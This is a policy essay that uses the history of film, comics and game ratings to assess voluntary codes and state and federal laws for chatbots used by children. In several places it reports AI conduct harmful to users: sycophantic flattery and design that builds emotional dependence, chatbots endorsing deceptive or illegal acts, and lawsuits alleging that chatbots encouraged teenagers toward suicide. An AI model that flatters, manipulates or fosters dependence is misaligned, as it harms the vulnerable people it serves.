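# What film, game, comics and app ratings suggest about self-regulatory codes for chatbots

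## What rating bodies do and how a chatbot differs from a film or a game

A rating body is an organisation, usually funded by an industry, that assigns age ratings to that industry's products. Film studios and game makers have run such bodies for decades, comics publishers had a similar but stricter one for more than fifty years, and the large app stores now give age ratings to the apps they carry. Most of these systems began while legislators were holding hearings or drafting bills. Chatbots, programs that converse in ordinary language, have reached the same point. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study by JCOTS, the Virginia legislature's commission on technology and science, reports that US state legislators introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills in 2026 and that 16 states had passed chatbot laws by the end of July.

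### The main systems

American publishers adopted the Comics Code in October 1954, when they were selling about 1.2 billion comic books a year, according to the Library of Congress (2022). The code's text, reproduced in CBLDF's *The Comics Code of 1954*, assigned enforcement to an "independent code authority", though the industry funded it. According to the historian Amy Kiste Nyberg, reviewers read each comic before publication and granted a Seal of Approval only if it met the code's 41 provisions and suited the youngest readers. Marvel left in 2001, and DC and Archie, the last two publishers to print the seal, dropped it in 2011.

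From 1934, Hollywood's studios enforced the Hays Code, a list of forbidden content. In 1968 they replaced it with age ratings, which now run from G (all ages) through PG, PG-13 and R to NC-17 (no one 17 or under). The Classification and Rating Administration (CARA) issues the ratings. The studios' trade association, the Motion Picture Association (MPA), set up CARA with the cinema owners' association. According to the MPA's *Classification and Rating Rules* (2020), CARA gets its money from the fees that producers and distributors pay to have films rated. Its raters must be parents with no other tie to the entertainment industry. MPA members must submit their films, but other companies may release theirs unrated.

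The Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB), a non-profit body founded by the games industry, has rated video games in the United States and Canada since 1994. Publishers pay a fee when they submit a boxed game. According to ESRB's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a rating has three parts: an age category, such as Teen or Mature; content descriptors, which are short phrases such as "blood" that give the reason for the category; and "interactive elements", which warn of such things as purchases or contact with other players.

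PEGI (Pan-European Game Information) has done similar work for most of Europe since 2003, when it replaced several national systems. The games industry's European federation developed it, and a Belgian non-profit company manages it across more than 35 countries, according to PEGI. PEGI's labels give a minimum age of 3, 7, 12, 16 or 18.

Germany has its own body, the USK, which games companies and retailers founded in 1994, according to *Youth Protection*, a page from the German games association, game. The USK issues labels for ages 0, 6, 12, 16 and 18, which have had legal backing from the Youth Protection Act since April 2003.

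Developers of apps and downloadable games mostly fill in a questionnaire and send nothing to an examiner. The International Age Rating Coalition (IARC), which the ESRB, PEGI, the USK and other bodies formed, turns one set of answers into ratings for many countries. Google's Play store has used it since 2015, according to the chronology of the ESRB. These ratings are self-declared, and software computes them from the developer's answers before any examiner has seen the product. An earlier ESRB questionnaire already gave developers an immediate, free rating, as GamesIndustry.biz's *ESRB rolls out no-cost ratings for downloadable games* reported. The growing number of products explains much of the change. PEGI once issued about 1,500 licences a year and now issues that many a day, according to the notes in Better Internet for Kids' *Online meeting with PEGI* (2026). Apple is not part of the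 coalition and runs its own rating system.

A chatbot app in either store therefore already carries an age rating, but the same chatbot generally has none when used in a web browser. The ESRB started rating websites in 1997 but stopped in 2003.

### Bans, labels and legal force

A code is a set of rules that an industry adopts for itself. The Comics Code and the Hays Code banned certain content for audiences of all ages, and a story that broke the rules had to change or go without approval. Film and game ratings only label content. CARA tells parents what a film contains but does not decide what filmmakers may put in it. Sellers can turn a label into something close to a ban, since most American cinemas refuse NC-17 films and console makers refuse games that the ESRB rates Adults Only. A ban would change what a chatbot writes for everyone, while a label would leave the output unchanged and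 rely on somebody to steer children away from it.

Rating systems also differ in legal force. Under self-regulation, an industry writes and enforces its own rules without legal backing, as with CARA and the ESRB. Under co-regulation, the industry may still write or run the rules, but a public authority approves them and can enforce them, as with the USK. A representative of the German states attends every USK examination decision and either adopts the committee's recommendation or appeals against it. According to the USK, the final rating is an administrative act, and a shop that ignores it risks a fine of up to €50,000. PEGI is harder to classify because the industry developed it but its legal standing varies by country. In Britain, its ratings have had statutory backing since 2012.

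### From a standard to less harm

These systems can protect children only through a chain of steps. Somebody writes a standard, somebody checks the product against it, and a label shows the result. A gate then keeps children from buying or opening the product, and a penalty deters companies from cheating. If every step works, children are exposed to less of the material, which reduces harm if the material was harmful.

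Suppose a 13-year-old wants a very violent game. To keep it from the child, the ESRB needs a criterion that separates Mature violence from Teen violence, its raters need to know about the worst scenes, and the box has to carry the right label. The publisher also needs a reason not to hide scenes, and the ESRB can impose fines of up to $1 million. The shop must then act as a gatekeeper, meaning a seller or platform that can refuse a product or a customer. A cashier can ask for identification, while an online shop relies on age assurance, which is any method of establishing a user's age, from a typed-in birthday to a document check or a prediction from behaviour. Even if all of this works, the child's exposure may not fall, because the child may play the game at a friend's house, and the game might not have harmed this child anyway.

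Evidence that one step in a rating system works does not show that the next one does. The ESRB publishes figures on how many parents know its ratings and how often shops turn children away. A rating body could do well on both measures without making any child better off.

### How a chatbot produces a reply

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program trained on huge quantities of text to predict which words are likely to come next. The company that operates the chatbot adds standing instructions, known as a system prompt, which might set a name, a tone or subjects to avoid. When the user types a message, the software combines it with those instructions, the conversation so far and, in many products, details stored from earlier chats. From all of this, the model generates a reply, one word or part of a word at a time. Because the model works with probabilities, the same question can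 get different answers. JCOTS points out that even the developers do not know in advance what a given reply will be.

This leaves an examiner with no finished work to look at. CARA issues a rating only after its board has viewed the completed film, and the certificate covers only that version. This difference was central to a recent dispute. In October 2025 Meta announced that a moderation tool for teenagers' Instagram accounts would be "guided by the PG-13 rating". Two weeks later the Motion Picture Association (MPA), which owns PG-13 as a trademark, sent a cease-and-desist letter. The MPA's *Meta Agrees to MPA’s Limits on “PG-13” References for Instagram Teen Accounts* (2026) sets out the resolution. Meta agreed to use the term much less and to state that its moderation systems are not the same as a ratings board. The MPA had a brand to protect, but its factual point is sound, because parents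 on the board watch every film in full and nobody does that for a stream of posts. Nor could anyone review a chatbot's replies before they exist.

Games already differ somewhat from films in this respect. ESRB raters do not play a game through before rating it, partly because players can take so many different routes, so they rely on the publisher to disclose what it contains. Disclosure works because the studio made the scenes and can list them, whereas a chatbot developer has no such list to provide.

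A chatbot's output also depends on the user. One child may get a chemistry lesson and another a love scene from the same app, and some users deliberately try to get around the restrictions. According to JCOTS, researchers have shown that users can prompt even well-trained models into misbehaving, and some research suggests that safeguards can fail over a long conversation. A rating can therefore at best describe what a chatbot tends to do for a certain kind of user under certain conditions.

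A chatbot can also change after release, because its operator can replace the model or rewrite the system prompt overnight without the user installing anything. JCOTS warns that a chatbot's performance can differ significantly two years later. Game raters have faced a milder form of this problem. According to Better Internet for Kids, PEGI sees little point in re-rating an old football game on a disc, but it planned to start re-classifying some existing games from October 2026, with online services a particular concern.

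On some services, users write the characters. Character.AI users invent a persona, give it a name and a greeting, and publish it for others to talk to, and the text they enter goes into the underlying model. Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026) collected the descriptions of 5.8 million characters for *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, which puts the platform's size at more than 20 million active users and 18 million characters. The platform's keyword filter had let through a character described as a "pedophile", which was still online several months after the researchers reported it. They also found that users disagree about whether the platform, the character's creator or the person chatting is responsible for an unwanted reply, which complicates any scheme of penalties. Older rating bodies mostly avoided this problem. CARA does not rate user-generated content, and the ESRB has used a notice to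 warn of it since 1997. Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it intended to bar under-18s.

The last difference is that film raters look for things they can point to, down to a single use of a strong swear word, while a chatbot may cause harm without any particular sentence being at fault. A content check on each message could therefore pass all of them. JCOTS is mainly concerned with emotional dependence, withdrawal from other people and delusions that grow over long exchanges, and links them to features such as sycophancy (a tendency to agree with the user) and replies that make it hard to leave. One six-month study in its review found that people who came for help with a task often drifted into more intimate use. The nearest precedent is in games, where PEGI has applied interactive-risk criteria since June 2026. These look at what a product does (spending, chat, pressure to return)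 rather than what it depicts.

### How many children use chatbots

A 2025 Pew Research Center survey, which JCOTS cites, found that 64% of American teenagers use chatbots and 28% use them almost daily. The Youth AI Safety Institute, an arm of the non-profit Common Sense Media, reports that 70% of teenagers use AI for schoolwork.

Figures for companionship are harder to interpret. Kieserman and colleagues cite an estimate from April and May 2025 that 72% of American teenagers had used an "AI companion", which is more than Pew found for chatbots of every kind, so the surveys must be counting different things. One reason can be seen in a British survey of 13- to 17-year-olds, also in the JCOTS study. In that survey, 79% had used a companion, but the preferred "companion", at 78%, was ChatGPT, a general-purpose product. The term companion chatbot therefore has to cover any conversational AI product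 that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support, as well as those that companies design for these purposes. A rating that applied only to apps marketed as companions would miss most of the use. All these surveys concern teenagers, so they don't show how many younger children use the same products.

### Protecting children and protecting the industry

People who run rating bodies are fairly open about having two aims. In *Safer Internet Day Inside the Entertainment Software Rating Board with Patricia Vance*, an interview with the ESA, the games industry's trade association, the ESRB's president said she was drawn to the job by the chance to help parents and by "helping to protect the industry from unnecessary regulation". The notes of the 2026 PEGI meeting describe self-regulation as needing some pressure from government, and industry adoption as a way to prevent regulation that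 would be worse for the platforms. When a code makes legislation less likely, whether or not it reduces harm, the effect is called deflection.

A self-regulatory code can keep legislators away without protecting children, or the reverse, so a record of few new laws is not evidence either way about harm. Two questions therefore matter about the systems for films, comics, games and apps. Did they reduce harm to children, or did they mainly keep legislators away? And which of their features would still work for a chatbot? A fine for concealing known risks might carry over with little change. CARA's practice of viewing the completed work could not, because a chatbot is never complete in the way a film is.

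## How the threat of law produced the codes, and whether they held legislation off

### How each code began

American comics publishers wrote their first code in 1948, when dozens of cities were restricting crime comics and some schools and churches were burning them. Most publishers never joined the scheme or soon left it. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham published *Seduction of the Innocent*, which blamed comics for juvenile delinquency, and a Senate subcommittee held hearings in New York in April and June. By October most publishers had formed a new association, adopted the longer-lasting Comics Code and hired a New York magistrate to enforce it. Dell, the largest publisher, stayed out and relied on its reputation for wholesome stories. In its report the next year, the subcommittee rejected government censorship and left the industry to regulate itself.

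Film studios faced censors who already had legal power. The Supreme Court ruled in 1915 that films were a business and not protected speech. That left states and cities free to license films, and many did. The studios wrote the Hays Code in 1930 and began to enforce it strictly in 1934, when Catholic groups were threatening a boycott and more government censorship looked likely. In 1952 the Court extended free-speech protection to films. Over the next 15 years the censorship boards weakened, and so did the Hays Code, as studios released films that plainly broke it.

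On 22 April 1968 the US Supreme Court decided two cases about children. *Ginsberg v. New York* upheld the conviction of a man who sold sex magazines to a 16-year-old at his Long Island lunch counter. A state could therefore keep some sexual material from children even if adults had a right to buy it. *Interstate Circuit v. Dallas* struck down an ordinance that let a city board decide which films were unsuitable for under-16s. Its standards used phrases such as "sexual promiscuity", which the Court found too vague for a filmmaker or cinema owner to follow. Jack Valenti, who ran the studios' trade association, concluded from the two rulings that a city with more precise standards might well succeed, and that studios could then face a different classification in every town. The industry's own age ratings began on 1 November that year.

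Game ratings started in 1993, when Sega began to rate its own games, including *Night Trap* and a bloodier version of *Mortal Kombat* than Nintendo's. Nintendo would not use a competitor's ratings. Senators Joseph Lieberman and Herb Kohl opened hearings that December, and in February 1994 Lieberman introduced a bill for a federal commission that could impose ratings if the industry's own fell short. The console publishers formed a trade association in the spring, and the ESRB opened in September. Makers of computer games backed a rival, the Recreational Software Advisory Council (RSAC), which based its labels on developers' answers to a questionnaire. Shops and most publishers eventually settled on the ESRB, and RSAC turned to labelling websites. In Europe, the EU's governments passed a resolution in March 2002 calling for age labels on games, and PEGI opened the following year.

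Each American industry modeled its self-regulation on the law it feared. Cities and states were banning certain kinds of comics, so the publishers' code did the same. The film studios expected age classification and introduced it themselves. The game publishers set up a ratings board in response to a proposed ratings commission.

### Offering just enough

The economists Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett modelled this behaviour in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), which studies why companies cut pollution before any law requires it. In their model, companies first choose how much to cut voluntarily. Campaigners see the result and decide whether organising is worth it. If they organise, both sides lobby and the legislature sets a standard. Because the companies move first, they can cut pollution just enough to keep the campaigners from organising.

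The quality of a code depends on how cheaply its critics could organise to get a law instead. Suppose a law is worth 100 to campaigners and would cost them 60 to get. They would gain 40 by campaigning, so a code worth 40 to them is enough to prevent the law. If campaigning costs only 20, the code must be worth 80. The industry will offer such a code as long as it costs less than the law and the lobbying against it would. Maxwell and colleagues found some support for this theory in the United States, where toxic emissions fell faster from 1988 to 1992 in states where more people belonged to environmental groups.

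In the first case the campaigners lose nothing by accepting the code, since the 40 it gives them equals the 100 they would get from a law minus the 60 in time and money they would spend fighting for it. Children are worse off. If the same numbers measure protection, children get 40 from the code, when a law would have given them 100. A code can therefore satisfy everyone who negotiated it and still protect children much less than the law it replaced.

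The example also assumes that the industry keeps its promise. Once campaigners have disbanded, they would have to organise all over again, and companies might follow the code less strictly. PEGI said at its June 2026 meeting that self-regulation needs some pressure from government, which fits this reading. The threat has to last for the code to keep its value. A code can also go wrong when only part of an industry joins. Publishers outside the 1948 comics code could go on selling what its members had given up.

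Courts also affect how good a code must be to head off legislation. Suppose a law is worth 100 to campaigners, campaigning takes 20 off whatever they gain, and the law has only an even chance of surviving a constitutional challenge. If the code stays in place when the law falls, a code worth 60 is enough. Campaigners who fight get 100 half the time and 60 the other half, an average of 80, which leaves 60 after subtracting the 20. If only one law in five survives, even a worthless code is enough. So where judges usually strike laws down, few may take effect whether or not the industry's code is any good.

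### What stopped the American bills

Lieberman's 1994 bill is the best evidence that a code can prevent legislation. The senators behind it had said they would prefer an industry system, and they dropped the bill when the industry created the ESRB. Courts had said little about violent games by then, so the ESRB is more likely than court rulings to explain why they dropped it.

Elsewhere, legislators kept regulating after a code existed. New York restricted the sale of crime and horror comics to minors in 1955, and Washington state began to license comics dealers. Washington's highest court struck down that state's law in 1958, and California's did the same to a Los Angeles County ordinance in 1959. Some official film boards also continued after film ratings began. Maryland kept its censors until 1981 and Dallas its classification board until 1993. The pattern is clearest with games. The ESRB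 was already rating them when Indianapolis, St. Louis County, Washington, Illinois, Michigan, Louisiana, Minnesota, Oklahoma and California passed laws on violent games, all of which federal courts blocked between 2001 and 2011.

Federal proposals failed in Congress, so courts never ruled on them. After the 1999 shooting at Columbine High School, the House of Representatives voted down an amendment that would have made it a crime to sell very violent material to children. The best-known bill on games was the Family Entertainment Protection Act, which Senators Hillary Clinton, Lieberman and Evan Bayh introduced in December 2005. A few months earlier, players had found a hidden sex scene in *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas*, which the ESRB had rated Mature without knowing about the scene. The bill would have fined shops for selling Mature or Adults Only games to under-17s, starting at $1,000,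 and required a yearly check of whether the ESRB's ratings were still consistent. The Senate's commerce committee never voted on the bill, and it lapsed when that Congress ended.

Both explanations fit the bill's failure. The industry could point to a working rating system, and federal judges blocked the Illinois and California game laws in the same month the senators introduced the bill. The bill died in committee with no record of why, so nobody can say how much each reason counted. Its design suggests that the ESRB had not dissuaded the sponsors from legislating, since they thought well enough of its ratings to base the law on them.

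The California law fined shops up to $1,000 for selling minors a game in which the player could kill, maim, dismember or sexually assault a human figure, if the game also appealed to a "deviant or morbid interest" and had no serious value for minors. The state had adapted this test from the one the Supreme Court approved in *Ginsberg*. The Court struck the law down by seven votes to two in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011). Justice Antonin Scalia's majority opinion held that games are speech, as books and films are, and that *Ginsberg* covers sexual material only. America had no tradition of keeping violent stories from children, he wrote, citing Grimms' fairy tales. California therefore had to show a compelling need for the law and draw it to fit that need closely. The state's studies found at best a small correlation between violent games and aggression, and the law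 did not cover violent cartoons or books.

California also argued that games are different because the player takes part. Scalia rejected this argument because readers of choose-your-own-adventure books take part too. Justice Samuel Alito, who agreed only with the result, thought the law was too vague but warned against assuming that new technology is just like the old.

In the ruling, Scalia noted that the ESRB's ratings already helped parents and kept many children from buying Mature games, and he thought that closing the modest gap that remained could hardly be a compelling interest. In the United States, then, the ratings hindered legislation partly through the First Amendment, because a voluntary system that works fairly well gives judges a reason to find a law unnecessary.

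American courts have also stopped governments from turning private ratings into law. In *Engdahl v. Kenosha* (1970), a federal court blocked a Wisconsin city from enforcing an ordinance that kept minors out of films based on the industry's own ratings. The city had let a private group make decisions about protected speech without legal standards or any appeal to a judge. *Entertainment Software Association v. Swanson* (2008) concerned a Minnesota law that set a $25 fine for anyone under 17 who bought or rented a game the ESRB had rated Mature or Adults Only. The trial judge ruled against the law, partly because it delegated the decision to the ESRB. The appeals court upheld the result because the state had not proved that such games harm children, although the judges hinted that their common sense suggested otherwise.

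If an American legislature writes its own standard, the standard may therefore be too vague, as in Dallas, or cover protected speech, as in *Brown*. If it borrows the industry's standard, it conflicts with *Engdahl*. Legislators in Germany, Britain and Australia face no such rule and have put the force of law behind game ratings. This comparison and the many blocked state laws suggest that American courts did more than American codes to prevent binding rules. The codes probably had the most influence in Congress.

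### Lawsuits and laws on chatbots

Families sued over chatbots before most legislators had a bill. Character.AI faced several suits from parents whose teenage children had harmed themselves or died by suicide after using it, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). Plaintiffs mostly argue that a chatbot is a defective product. Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire* lists the usual claims: the design was unreasonably dangerous, and the company failed to warn of known risks, released the product without adequate testing, and marketed it as safe for children. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let one of the cases against Character.AI go ahead and declined, at that early stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before an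 appeals court could rule on the point.

States and other plaintiffs have since sued too. Pennsylvania sued Character.AI in May 2026 over a chatbot that allegedly posed as a licensed mental-health professional. In June, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, as Tulfo and Liu (2026) reported in *States Step in Where Congress Stalls on AI Safeguards for Kids*. A father has also sued Google over his son's death. Axios, in *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026), suggested that the growing number of cases could push Congress to act before judges set the standards. In the economic model, lawsuits make campaigning cheaper because lawyers who work for a share of the damages bear much of the cost, and each case produces evidence and testimony that legislators can use.

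Companies responded as the model predicts. In September 2025, Semafor's *Uncommon bonds* reported that some firms were tightening their rules, possibly to ward off federal regulation. OpenAI announced new safety features for teenagers that week, shortly after a family sued it, alleging that ChatGPT had coached their son towards suicide.

California legislated anyway. Its SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, defined as systems able to meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over several conversations. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis of a follow-up bill, lists the duties. An operator must have and publish a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis line. If it knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is an AI, suggest a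 break at least every three hours and take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit output. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. From July 2027, operators must also report annually to the state's suicide prevention office.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 in October 2025 but vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have kept minors from using any companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or engage in sexual talk. Common Sense Media, which had sponsored the vetoed bill, then joined OpenAI to propose a ballot measure on chatbots. Other child-safety groups objected to its content and the process, and the two dropped it. Legislators took up parts of the proposal in two new bills. SB 1119 passed the state senate 39 to 0. As it stood in July 2026, it required risk assessments and yearly independent audits,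 and it limited children by default to an hour per conversation and two hours a day. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reported in September that Newsom had signed a set of child-safety bills that includes limits on chatbot sessions.

Other states have mostly followed the SB 243 pattern of disclosure, crisis referral and limits on manipulation. Protzmann's *AI Chatbot Companions* compares their laws. Washington's and Connecticut's take effect in January 2027, and both restrict techniques that build emotional dependence, such as acting hurt when the user wants to leave. Laws in Georgia, Idaho and Iowa follow in July 2027. Oregon allows injured users to sue for $1,000 per violation, and Georgia sets penalties of up to $10,000 for each knowing violation. New York's legislature went further in June 2026 and passed S 9051,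 which would bar companies from offering companion chatbots to under-18s. The state's attorney general could seek up to $25,000 per violation, according to Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026). As of August, the bill had yet to be enacted.

Congress is considering several chatbot bills but has enacted none. The most restrictive is the GUARD Act, which Senator Josh Hawley introduced in October 2025 and the Senate's judiciary committee rewrote and unanimously approved in April 2026. As rewritten, the *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would bar minors from AI companions and would require companies to verify that every companion user is an adult, for which a typed-in birthday would not be enough. The committee narrowed the age-check requirement, which had covered chatbots of all kinds in the first draft.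 It also raised the maximum fine from $100,000 to $250,000 per offence for companies that knowingly or recklessly offer a chatbot that engages minors in sexually explicit conduct or induces them to harm themselves or others. The bill has been on the Senate's calendar since May, and there was no report of a floor vote by early December.

The House passed a broader package, the KIDS Act, on 29 June 2026. PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) called its future unclear because the Senate has its own versions of some of the measures. In August the Senate's commerce committee voted unanimously for one of these, the Kids Online Safety Act, as Hagen (2026) reported in *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*. According to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*, it was one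 of four proposals the committee advanced that day, some of them on chatbots, and several senators had dismissed the House package as "toothless". Any bill that has not passed both chambers when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

It is not yet clear whether the First Amendment will protect chatbots as it protected games. A rule that a chatbot must remind a child to take a break looks more like product regulation than like California's ban on violent games. The GUARD Act's ban is harder to classify because its definition of a companion depends partly on what the chatbot writes, such as responses "suggesting affection or attachment". A company could argue that this singles out speech by its content. Age checks for sexual material are more likely to survive a challenge, since the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring them for pornography websites in *Free Speech Coalition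 v. Paxton* (2025). If judges treat most chatbot rules as product safety, more laws will survive, and a voluntary code will have to offer more to forestall them.

### Mild laws as an alternative to codes

Chatbot companies can also respond to a strong bill by supporting a weak one. In March 2026, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared bills in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho. All six resembled a law that Oregon had just passed, but added exceptions. Five exempted chatbots housed inside another service, which could leave out products from Meta and Google. The bills also limited who could sue, and the strictest let only the state's attorney general enforce it. They applied the children's rules only where the company clearly knew the user's age. Arizona's children's rules, for example, covered only minors with accounts, so they would not apply to a child using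 the free version without one.

Google supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and its representative suggested changes to the text at a hearing in Hawaii. Neither Google nor the sponsors answered Transformer's questions about who had drafted the exceptions. The similar wording is suggestive but does not show who wrote them. A vice president of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group that counts Google and OpenAI as members, told Transformer that he had seen no model bill and that Google had simply been consistent about what it wanted. His group itself objected that the Hawaii bill might require companies to collect more data to find out who is a minor.

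Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance, a campaign group, feared that legislators would feel they had "fixed the problem" while minors remained unprotected. Some parents in Colorado took the same view. In *When “Child Safety” Protects Big Tech Instead*, slowtechrevolution describes waiting to testify against the state's bill beside Cynthia Montoya, whose 13-year-old daughter died by suicide after a chatbot had drawn her into sexual conversations, and argues that the bill would be worse than no law. That is plausible if legislators lose interest in the subject once they have passed a weak law. A code deflects legislation in the same way. The argument is less plausible where the weak law can be a first step, as SB 243 was in California.

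Georgia and Idaho have since enacted their bills. Georgia's was the one without the exemption for chatbots inside other services.

### Voluntary schemes and the case for legal duties

An essay in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, proposes a rating system for AI modelled on the one for films. Developers could submit a model to an outside evaluator, which would test it against published criteria and give it a label such as "child-safe" or "mental-health appropriate". A council of developers, state regulators, consumer groups and academics would run the system. Its members would serve staggered terms to prevent any faction from taking over. State attorneys general would use existing consumer-protection laws to pursue companies that faked or misrepresented a rating. The main argument for the system is that 50 sets of state rules would be expensive to follow.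 A large company has a legal department, but the average startup, with a budget of about $55,000 a month, may have to leave the market.

This is close to Valenti's reasoning in 1968, when studios faced the prospect of a different film board in every city. The enforcement plan also avoids the trouble in *Engdahl*, because a state that punishes a false label does not give the label itself the force of law. The essay is less convincing on history. It says the film ratings' success came from public accountability and the studios' concern for their reputations, "not from government coercion". But the ratings began six months after two Supreme Court rulings had made government classification more likely. A plan for voluntary AI ratings needs to explain what would keep companies in the scheme if such pressure went away.

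The Center for Industry Self-Regulation has started a more modest effort, the *AI Chatbot Accountability Initiative*. The center is part of BBB National Programs, a non-profit that runs self-regulation schemes for American advertisers. Through the initiative, it invites chatbot developers, consumer brands, mental-health professionals and campaign groups to discuss the safety of young users. The center argues that the industry "cannot wait" for lawmakers to shape the rules. BBB National Programs' advertising unit for children has published a matrix of risks and good practices. So far the initiative has no binding standard, examination or penalty, so it is better described as a forum that might produce a code.

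The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, makes the fullest argument for industry standards. Its *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) accepts some legal duties, including crisis referrals for suicidal children and a setting on phones and computers that lets a parent mark the user as a child. For most other matters it prefers parental controls and shared industry baselines, for example on when to pass a conversation about self-harm to a human. It opposes a "duty of care", a general legal duty to prevent harm to minors. It argues that nobody can say in advance what counts as harm, so companies would protect themselves by blocking useful conversations about mental health, eating disorders or sexuality. It also argues that bans would cut off teenagers who have nobody else to talk to at night, and that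 age checks would reduce adults' privacy.

These objections are serious, and the one about vague wording has good legal precedent. The July version of SB 1119 would have made operators prevent "excessively sycophantic" responses, which it defined as validating the user to increase engagement, to an extent likely to impair the user's autonomy or choices. A developer could fairly ask how to test for that before release, much as a Dallas cinema owner might have asked what the city meant by encouraging promiscuity. However, ITIF also opposes mandatory warning labels, on the grounds that most people ignore them and many children do not understand them. If that is right, it counts against film-style ratings too, and a "child-safe" label would do little good on its own.

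Supporters of legal duties start from the companies' incentives. ITIF treats the popularity of flattering chatbots as a reason to leave them alone, and cites research in which users preferred them even when they gave bad advice. The California committee draws the opposite conclusion from similar evidence. Researchers at Stanford found that chatbots endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than people did, and that users who received flattering answers became surer that they were right and more inclined to come back. A company that follows demand will therefore keep the flattery despite the harm, and would lose customers if it joined a voluntary standard that removed it. The film and game codes rarely had to require members to remove something customers liked, since a studio could still sell an R-rated film to adults and the label did not make the film less enjoyable.

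The critics also doubt that public enforcement will be enough. Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI regulation, told Transformer that attorneys general often lack the staff and have to ask legislators for money. This is why so much of the lobbying concerns families' right to sue. The same doubt applies to the ProMarket plan, which leaves enforcement to attorneys general, although the essay calls for more funding and technical staff. Business groups reply that detailed duties are themselves a burden. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 1119 unless legislators cut back its compliance requirements, and the American Innovators Network objected to the cost for startups.

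In the economic model's terms, chatbot companies are bargaining late and from a weak position. State laws are already multiplying, and votes of 39 to 0 suggest that campaigners need little effort to pass each new one. A code would have to offer nearly as much as a law to stop the next bill, and none of the three proposals comes close yet. Unlike the earlier codes, they also don't resemble the laws that companies are trying to avoid. Legislators want crisis procedures, audits and limits on manipulative design, which age or suitability labels would not provide. Companies have a more realistic chance in Congress, where they could offer a code as part of a bargain for one national standard in place of many state ones.

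### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI, the company at the centre of the early lawsuits, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. The company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (Character.AI Team, 2026). It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (The News International, 2026). Losses on that scale could have bankrupted it without any lawsuits, so the case is weak evidence that litigation alone can close a chatbot company.

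The platform will probably survive. The Character.AI Team's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winning bidder. It offered more than $32 million in cash and other consideration for the app, the brand and the AI models. Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to some of the technology. A bankruptcy judge in Delaware will consider both deals on 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete them at the end of the month.

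The attorneys general of 42 states have objected to the transfer of Character.AI users' chat histories to a buyer. The News International put the number of American accounts at about 21 million, more than 2 million of them belonging to minors. The company replied that no under-18 accounts or data would go to the buyer. The attorneys general want the buyer to remain bound by Character.AI's privacy promises to its users. The same question would arise if a company that had signed a voluntary safety code were sold, because a buyer that had never joined the code would have no duty to follow it unless a court or a contract imposed one.

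## What the standards cover and how they change

Signing up to a code commits a company to little until the rules define what counts as harmful. In the older systems, that definition depended largely on who wrote the rules. Comics publishers drew up their own list of prohibitions. CARA asks a panel of parents to judge each film, and the German games body drafts its rules with ministries, churches and youth groups.

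### The Comics Code and its evidence

History Matters' *Good Shall Triumph over Evil* reproduces the 1954 code in full. Some of the code's rules obviously relate to children's safety. Stories could not "explicitly present the unique details and methods of a crime" or show unusual ways of hiding a weapon. Its advertising rules banned ads for knives, fireworks, alcohol and tobacco. The code also forbade ridicule of any religious or racial group.

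Other rules barred comics from showing police, judges or officials in a way that might "create disrespect for established authority", and required good to triumph over evil "in every instance". Much of the rest covered taste and morals. Comics could not treat divorce as funny or desirable, love stories had to emphasise "the sanctity of marriage", and writers had to use good grammar wherever possible. Nobody had identified any harm to children from reading slang or stories about corrupt policemen.

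The rules also affected some publishers more than others. No comic could have "horror" or "terror" in its title, and the word "crime" could not appear alone on a cover. EC Comics, which published *The Vault of Horror*, depended on such titles, so the rules suited competitors that did not.

A last clause prohibited anything "contrary to the spirit and intent of the code", even if no rule mentioned it. The code did not mention drugs, for example, but its administrators treated them as forbidden. In 1971, at the suggestion of a federal health department, Marvel wrote a Spider-Man story about the dangers of drug abuse and had to publish it without the seal. The publishers' association, the Comics Magazine Association of America, soon changed the code to allow stories that showed drug use as harmful. Earlier that year it had again allowed vampires and werewolves, if they resembled those of classic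 literature, and corrupt officials, if the story punished them. The association's *Comics Code 1989* (1989) revised the rules again, and its preamble still included a promise of "decent and wholesome comic books".

The best-known evidence behind the first code was unreliable. Wertham based *Seduction of the Innocent* on his work with troubled children, but the book had no citations and readers could not check his cases. The Library of Congress opened his papers to researchers generally in 2010. Carol Tilley, who teaches library science at the University of Illinois, compared his case notes with the book. In a 2012 article quoted in SF Encyclopedia's *Wertham, Fredric*, she concluded that he had "manipulated, overstated, compromised, and fabricated evidence".

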